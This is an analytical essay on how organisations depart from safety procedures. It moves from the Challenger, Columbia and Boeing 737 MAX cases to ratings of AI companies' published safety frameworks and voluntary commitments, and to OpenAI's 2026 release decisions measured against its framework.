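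Several managers continued to count on the second ring. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager at the time, said he expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted together badly. That view was coherent, but it meant he had approved the waiver on a more optimistic assumption than the one it recorded. Marshall's problem reports still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

The table lists the flights after which inspectors found damage or signs of heat on O-rings in the booster's field joints or nozzle joints. It also includes flight 51-J, which had neither but flew under the launch constraint.

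| Flights | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2 (November 1981) | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion in any recovered field joint | The next readiness review did not discuss it, and Marshall did not enter it in its tracking system |
| STS-6 (April 1983) | Heat reached primary rings in both nozzle joints | The next readiness review did not discuss it |
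| 41-B (February 1984) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Marshall opened a problem report but decided that it did not constrain launches |
| 41-C, 41-D (April and August 1984) | Erosion in a nozzle joint and heat or erosion in a field joint on both flights | Headquarters had ordered a formal review of the seals just before 41-C, and Thiokol finished it in August 1985 |
| 51-C (January 1985) | Gas passed primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring, on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely, but called the condition acceptable |
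| 51-D, 51-B, 51-G (April to June 1985) | Nozzle erosion on all three; on 51-B one primary ring never sealed and the secondary ring eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July |
| 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B, 61-C (July 1985 to January 1986) | Nozzle damage on five of the six flights, and field-joint damage on two | The booster project manager waived the constraint for all six |

On a strict reading, the rule on open problems should have applied from 1981, when gas first damaged a ring in a joint rated 1R, but Marshall did not track that damage. After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and noted that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. The Level I review approved the next flight on the basis of this margin of about 5%, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The rule required a reason to believe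 that the problem would not occur, but NASA had argued that it might occur and would do no harm. A defender could say that the problem was a leak rather than erosion, though Marshall had opened its report because of erosion.

On 51-B the erosion reached 0.171 inches, compared with a revised prediction of 0.070 inches for that joint. Marshall concluded that the preflight leak test had been too weak to reveal a badly seated ring, and raised the test pressure. This probably also did harm, because the higher pressure blew holes in the putty through which gas could reach the rings. As Marshall raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

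Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's project manager for the boosters, both imposed the launch constraint and waived it. He told the Commission that a constraint meant he had to address the problem at each readiness review. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in the papers for any review, an undeclared departure from the reporting rule, and Levels I and II did not know that the constraint existed.

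In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called this an error, but because of it Challenger flew five days later without a recorded waiver.

NASA had also narrowed a reporting rule, which made it easier to leave problems unreported. Until March 1983, Level III had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Level II. NASA then required it to report only problems with shared hardware and physical interfaces. The safety director who proposed the change told the Commission that he had wanted to streamline the system. Under the new rule, Marshall could argue that it no longer had to report much of the erosion, but it still had to report launch constraints.

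In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at NASA headquarters on the full history of O-ring erosion. They recommended speeding up work on a fix and continuing to fly in the meantime. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next launch.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The O-rings on the coldest earlier flight, 51-C, had been at 53°F (12°C). That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented about 14 charts by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

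The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. In Thiokol's bench tests, researchers compressed a ring between metal plates, then separated the plates to simulate ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Boisjoly also described the grease behind the primary rings on 51-C, which escaping gas had turned jet black. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F.

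Someone on the call objected that gas had also passed an O-ring on flight 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, and the temperatures of those flights showed no pattern. The Commission later added the undamaged flights. Its counts for the field joints, leaving out one flight whose boosters sank, are as follows.

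| O-ring temperature | Damaged | Undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

Seven of the 23 flights had damage. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven is

C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855,

or about 0.4%. The leak test could be responsible instead, because all four cold flights came after Marshall had raised its pressure for field joints to 200 pounds. But among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 others. The equivalent probability is 15/1,365, or 1.1%, so the leak test does not explain the pattern away. Both figures are somewhat too impressive, since they use a dividing line that the Commission chose after seeing the data.

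Edward Tufte, a statistician, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a proper chart of this evidence would have persuaded NASA to wait. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all these temperatures that night, and that Tufte had confused the air temperatures with the ring temperatures.

Mulloy told Thiokol that its data did not change the reasons for flying. He complained that the company was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for boosters, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

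The discussion in Utah took half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers agreed that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. NASA had not counted on the second ring as a full backup since 1982, though according to its list of critical items the ring should work in the first moments of ignition.

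Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol was used to defending its readiness to fly, but that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly described the same reversal. Everyone agreed that the data were inconclusive, so the reversal decided the outcome. Inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait if Thiokol had been asked to show that the launch was safe, but they became a reason to go ahead when it had to show that the launch was unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out while questioning Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. No rule required the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, and Lund said that he did not notice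 the change until several days later.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, raised a different objection while his colleagues were conferring. He understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called that asinine because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even if the air stayed at 100 below zero for several hours. Mulloy's interpretation may have matched the specification's wording, but on McDonald's account it made the limit almost meaningless.

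At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to warn him that bad weather might delay recovery of the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that Level III was responsible for the question and had settled it, and that nobody needed a waiver because no launch criterion covered the joint's temperature. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of Level I testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

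### Competing explanations

After three days of testimony in February 1986, Rogers was already calling the launch procedure "clearly flawed" (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*). In its final report, the commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally and concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It considered it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the people in charge had known all the facts.

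The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later that year, put more weight on years of poor technical decisions than on poor communication. The August 1985 briefing supports the committee's view, since officials who saw the record of erosion let the flights continue. The Commission's emphasis on communication is more convincing for the night before the launch, when Aldrich never had the chance to object.

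Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, says that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300.

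NASA's managers pointed to their record of successful flights, but 24 successes are weak evidence for either estimate over the other. The probability of such a record is 0.99²⁴, or 79%, if the risk is 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. The record favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.3. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate much closer to the engineers' figure.

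Feynman also objected to the claim that the joints had a safety factor of three because gas had eroded only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. If a bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, he argued, it has no safety factor at all, since its designers did not expect cracks. He wanted to know whether such reasoning was confined to the boosters, so he examined the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. For one set of turbine blades, the rule changed roughly as follows:

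1. Two sample engines had to run without failure for twice as long as the certified time, and a cracked blade counted as a failure.
2. NASA applied the test to separate components and no longer to whole engines.
3. After a crack turned up at 1,375 seconds, NASA certified the blades for 1,375 seconds, when a safety factor of two would have meant half that time.
4. Some argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure. By that standard no engine had failed.

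NASA revised the rule just as it was about to constrain the programme. Feynman conceded that the final argument might be correct, because cracks might grow too slowly to break a blade during a flight, but NASA had weakened the rule before anyone had established that.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She had begun by looking for misconduct, but according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, actions she had taken for violations followed NASA's rules. Waivers are the clearest example, since NASA granted them through a procedure with its own paperwork and signatures.

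Vaughan called the process that she found the normalisation of deviance, by which a group comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable. At NASA it went through a recurring sequence:

1. Inspectors found damage that the design did not predict.
2. Officials acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought.
3. Engineers studied the damage and found a cause or a margin of safety.
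4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and returned, and the group judged later damage against this new standard.

No single step had to look reckless. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders. Her account explains why Thiokol's own engineers had recommended flight after flight, which would be puzzling if they had spent years fighting reckless managers.

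Engineers who took part in the teleconference have disputed the claim that it was normal. Boisjoly testified that it reversed the usual burden of proof. McDonald thought NASA was about to launch outside the motor's qualified range, and developed his criticism in a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). In a new afterword to *Normal Accidents* (1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan explained the decision by culture rather than power. On his reading, the customer and the senior managers simply overrode the people who knew most about the seals.

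Vaughan is most convincing about the period up to 1984, when almost everyone involved accepted the erosion and recorded their reasons. She is less convincing about 1985, because Marshall broke a written rule that year by not reporting the launch constraint. Each account fits part of the evidence from the last night. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol suggests that he respected the procedure, and Mason's remark about hats suggests that rank counted for more than the engineering. But Lund's failure to notice the switch in the burden of proof is what Vaughan would predict.

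### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003, and seven more astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered through the hole when the shuttle came back into the atmosphere.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a history much like that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements did not allow the external tank to shed debris, but foam from the tank had struck the shuttle on many flights. Over the years managers came to treat these strikes as a maintenance matter between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster, having come from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. Managers did not class the October strike as an in-flight anomaly, a classification that would have required them to resolve the problem,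 and they gave the engineers a deadline that fell after the next launch.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite or telescope pictures of the wing. Managers turned down the requests because nobody had shown that the pictures were necessary. The board observed that the engineers once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe, which they had little chance of doing without pictures.

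The recurrence is good evidence that the pattern did not depend on Mulloy or Mason, since other people were in charge by then. It is weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory than it looks, because she helped the board write its comparison of the two accidents, and investigators with a theory in mind find matching facts more easily. However, the foam strikes, the classifications and the refused requests are documented and do not depend on her interpretation.

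### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees are supposed to act for the FAA, although the company pays them. The declared procedure therefore relies on Boeing to tell the FAA what the agency needs to know.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure studied about 600,000 pages of records for its 2020 report, *Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. In the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification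 work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf agreed.

The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the simulator result. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

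These are undisclosed departures from a system that relies on disclosure, though it is harder to say what each person intended. Democratic staff wrote the report, and senior Republicans on the committee did not endorse it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the one who stood trial. The committee also described a failure that no disclosure rule would have caught. Both the FAA and Boeing maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations, and if so, people could follow the certification rules and still approve a dangerous aircraft.

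After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel's report of February 2024 drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. By then Boeing had adopted a formal safety management system, with written policies on reporting hazards and protecting those who report them. The panel found that senior managers and other employees understood this system differently. Many employees could not explain their role in it, partly because the documents were complicated and Boeing kept changing them. Some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

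The panel's interviews are good evidence that employees did not understand the policy, because someone who cannot explain their role in a procedure is unlikely to be feigning ignorance. But the panel did not investigate particular aircraft, and its interviews cannot show how often employees did unsafe work because they did not understand the policy.

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, the cover for an unused exit, soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. In its 2025 report, the NTSB found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created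 one and that inspection didn't happen.

None of this appeared in the paperwork. A program that compared the factory's log with the prescribed process would have found no record of a removal and therefore no missing inspection. Investigators worked out what had happened from marks on the plug and a photograph, texted between workers, that showed the plug closed without its bolts. They could not establish who had opened or closed it.

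The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision more than the workers. Of the 24 people on the team responsible for doors, only one had experience opening a door plug, and he was on holiday. Boeing's instructions on removals were hard to follow, and the company had known for years that employees did not consistently comply with them. Like the workers at the French nuclear plants, Boeing's workers departed from procedures without reporting it, but some at Boeing may not have known they were breaking a rule.

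### What investigators know that managers did not

Accident investigators already know the outcome of the decisions they examine. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated the outcome they had been told as considerably more probable than did people who had been told none, a tendency called hindsight bias. When he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they largely failed to ignore it.

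Hindsight affects how people read the O-ring record. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, sums up the Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident". A reader who knows about the leak picks out the O-ring warnings from thousands of documents. Managers in 1985 had to deal with warnings about many other components, most of which never caused a disaster. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, told the Commission that the boosters had seemed among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

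Dated records reduce the problem of hindsight but do not remove it. Boisjoly's memo warning that a leak in a field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" dates from July 1985, before the accident, so knowledge of the accident cannot have influenced it. Records can also correct testimony. Mulloy told the Commission that everyone knew about the O-ring concerns and that the flight readiness papers would show it, but the papers for Challenger's last flight contained nothing about them.

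Selection is harder to deal with, because governments rarely investigate organisations this way unless they have had an accident. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations routinely waive their safety rules, and that doing so does not affect their safety.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely waives rules | 9 | 891 |
| Does not | 1 | 99 |

Investigators who studied only the ten accidents would find that nine of them followed waivers and might well blame the waivers, although the risk is 1% in both rows. To learn whether waivers are dangerous, they would also need the right-hand column. Nobody knows how many organisations have the habits Vaughan described but have never had a disaster.

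Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the main engines, but no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. By the time of the Columbia accident, according to its investigation board, NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,200 of the roughly 4,200 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Managers could therefore learn almost nothing from a waiver about which component would fail. That doesn't make the waivers harmless, because the evidence against the O-rings was mostly physical. Hot gas was reaching seals that the designers had meant it never to touch, and an engineer could see the danger in that without knowing how other organisations behaved.

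After the runway crash at Bedford, the NTSB could obtain figures on other crews, but no one has made a comparable count for launch constraints or missing removal records.

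## Rating AI companies on their published safety commitments

Accident investigators can demand a company's internal records, but researchers who compare AI companies usually cannot, so they rate the companies on published documents. Some score the wording of a company's promises, while others look for public evidence that the company has kept them.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

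Companies set out their promises about the most dangerous AI capabilities in frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a fairly detailed one, the *Preparedness Framework*, which it rewrote in April 2025. In May 2026, it published a second framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

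OpenAI tracks a few categories of risk, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented pathways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One unusually exact threshold for self-improvement requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

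A decision about a new model then goes roughly as follows:

1. Staff test the model in each tracked category and compile the results in a capabilities report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the report and assesses which level the model has reached.
3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development.
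4. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The leadership may accept remaining risks, and may also decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

The framework also has an exception clause that lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are adequate by comparing them with competitors' practices. A rival's careless release could therefore allow OpenAI to use weaker safeguards.

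Companies can amend their frameworks too. Under the policy in force in 2025, the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, approved changes in consultation with a separate trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone checking a release against such a policy has to find the version in force on the release date, as with a registry entry for a medical trial.

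An AI company publicly reports the tests and safeguards of a released model in a system card. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. A reader can compare these with the framework to see whether OpenAI tested every category, which level it assigned and which safeguards it described. However, the promise covers only "major deployments", and OpenAI writes the account of its own decision. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

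### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it addresses in exemplary detail. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. The table gives the scores of seven companies, with figures for all 12 in the last two rows.

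| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
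| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that many omissions are a matter of choice, particularly in governance, where companies can borrow arrangements such as risk committees and internal audits from older industries. But 54% is probably somewhat too high an estimate of what is feasible, because each score involves judgement, and taking the highest of 12 scores on every criterion also selects scores that were mistakenly generous.

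Some of the best scores also went to companies with less advanced models. These companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

The low scores partly reflect an aspirational standard, so 18% does not mean a company manages 18% of its risks. More important for comparing promises with practice, Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague wording makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell whether it has kept its commitments. For example, most of the companies set thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

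Some companies made their wording vaguer during the study. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises to involve outsiders. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI research progressing at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, but changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) described its new definitions as sharper because they concentrate on the most critical threats. Their focus may be sharper, but the number made it easier for outsiders to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

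In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and publicly explained why (Anthropic, 2026). The explanation makes the revision easier to judge but does not restore the commitment. Stelling and colleagues had scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so the highest score in the table belongs to a superseded document.

The scheme described earlier for preregistered psychology studies multiplied a plan's strictness by its consistency with the published paper. Stelling and colleagues measure something close to strictness alone. Their approach avoids rewarding companies for promising little, but a company can earn marks for a promise it does not keep. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card.

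### Scoring visible conduct

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether companies had done what they promised. Sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments with the US government in 2023 and 2024, covering matters such as testing models for dangerous uses, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then searched for documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had kept its promise, and 0 otherwise.

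The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, both lower than for any other commitment. Counting Palantir's score as 0% in the first average and 100% in the second would account for the difference exactly, and the paper gives both scores for Palantir in different places.

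Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But if each scorer awarded a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on half the scores by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.5. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the commitments, so more careful scorers might not have agreed much more often.

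The commitments also did not suit every company. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The average among the eight that did make them was 84%. Promises to protect model weights made little sense for companies that largely did not develop models.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They may already have been doing much of what they promised, and they may simply publish more than smaller companies.

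### A broader rating in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rates companies on both their promises and their conduct. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, tests of current models, incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights.

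Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average of 2.28 fell 0.02 short of a C+, so its drop from C+ in the previous edition could reflect a very small change. The institute publishes only the experts' average scores, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. By contrast, Stelling, Wang and their colleagues published a reason for every score.

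The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. A study that checked only whether companies kept their current promises could miss this change, because a company cannot break a pledge it has withdrawn.

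Mistral, the French company that came last, replied that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, since a developer has much less control over a model once other people have copies. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that Mistral had ignored repeated invitations to complete the survey. A stronger answer, which holds whether or not the index suits open models, is that Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but, according to Stelling and colleagues, had not published the framework it promised there.

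### Which promises an outsider can check

In the White House commitments, companies promise to include AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. This promise is much easier to rate than OpenAI's promise to deploy a model with High capability only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

| | Including AI systems in a bug bounty | Sufficiently minimising risk |
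|---|---|---|
| Where to look | The programme's published rules | The system card |
| Evidence that the company kept the promise | The rules cover AI systems | A description of safeguards, with no agreed standard for judging them |
| Evidence that it broke the promise | The rules exclude AI systems or do not mention them | Only an extreme case, such as deployment with no safeguards |
| Code | Kept or broken | Usually cannot tell |

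Salesforce counted its bounty programme towards its commitments, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point for it because Salesforce did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Even if Salesforce privately pays for reports of flaws in those systems, a bounty is supposed to attract reports, and researchers will not respond to an offer they do not know about.

For the second promise, suppose a system card reports that safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests. Readers may disagree about whether this is enough, and OpenAI has set no figure to settle it. Its leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so in most cases the company has kept the promise if its leadership thinks it has. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally specifies no level of assurance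 for safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that a measurable standard might be a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. No company had set one. An evaluator could test whether a model meets this standard with a series of independent attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of n failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 failures in a row would be reasonable evidence that the company had met the standard. The company would still have to specify what kinds of attempt count, because a skilled attacker may succeed far more often than an evaluator working from a standard list.

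Precise commitments can also cost a company money. Under California's SB 53, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them so vaguely that nobody can prove a violation.

### When silence counts as failure

The main weakness of these ratings is that they treat undisclosed practices as absent. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 if their search found no adequate evidence, whatever the reason. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling the public. They defend the approach by arguing that companies should show how they meet their public commitments. This is a reasonable demand, but a 0 does not mean that the company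 broke its promise.

How much silence reveals depends on the practice. Suppose a share p of companies have a certain safeguard, a share d of those disclose it, and no company falsely claims to have it. The probability that a silent company has the safeguard is then

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

An unadvertised bug bounty is nearly useless, but a programme to detect spying by employees may work better if it is secret. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies include AI systems in a bug bounty and 95% of those advertise it. A company that doesn't mention doing so then has only about a 5% chance of doing it. If half also have a programme to detect spying but only 10% of those disclose it, a company that doesn't mention such a programme still has about a 47% chance of having one. Wang and colleagues would give both companies a 0. Their low scores for model security are therefore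 weaker evidence of neglect than their low scores for bug bounties.

Stelling and colleagues also give 0% when a company does not mention a practice. Their choice is easier to defend because they are rating the framework as a public document, and an unpublished promise does not help hold a company to account. The score is wrong only if someone treats it as a measure of how the company behaves.

The Future of Life Institute tries to fill some gaps with a survey that asks about topics such as outside testing before release and the use of models inside the company. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it. The other five companies' answers may be more informative than their websites, but are still self-reported.

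Ratings can also err in a company's favour. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can thus raise its score by publicising good work it already does, without changing how it builds or releases its models.

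## AI release decisions compared with the framework in force

A researcher can study a single release decision by comparing what the company did with the framework in force that day. Ratings of dozens of promises reveal little about any one decision. In 2026 OpenAI published enough for at least a partial comparison on three of its decisions. A fourth case, at Anthropic, concerns a change to the rules themselves.

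### Missing risk tiers

The second of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Tiers 1 to 3 describe how capable a model is in a category.

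The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of failing to apply these tiers to three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards assign no tier in any category. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, doesn't mention the tiers either. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with California's SB 53, and pointed to the older *Preparedness Framework*, under which it had assessed the models.

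The wording commits OpenAI to less than the accusation suggests. OpenAI promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It also promised to record its results in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it did not expressly promise to publish the tier. Forlini writes that OpenAI committed to different mitigations at each tier, but the published tables contain only descriptions and examples.

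| Category | Tiers in the governance framework | Counterpart in the *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three; the third repeats the definition of Critical | Cybersecurity |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three; the second and third repeat the definitions of High and Critical | Biological and chemical; the rest only a subject of research |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
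| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | AI self-improvement in part; other relevant abilities only a subject of research |

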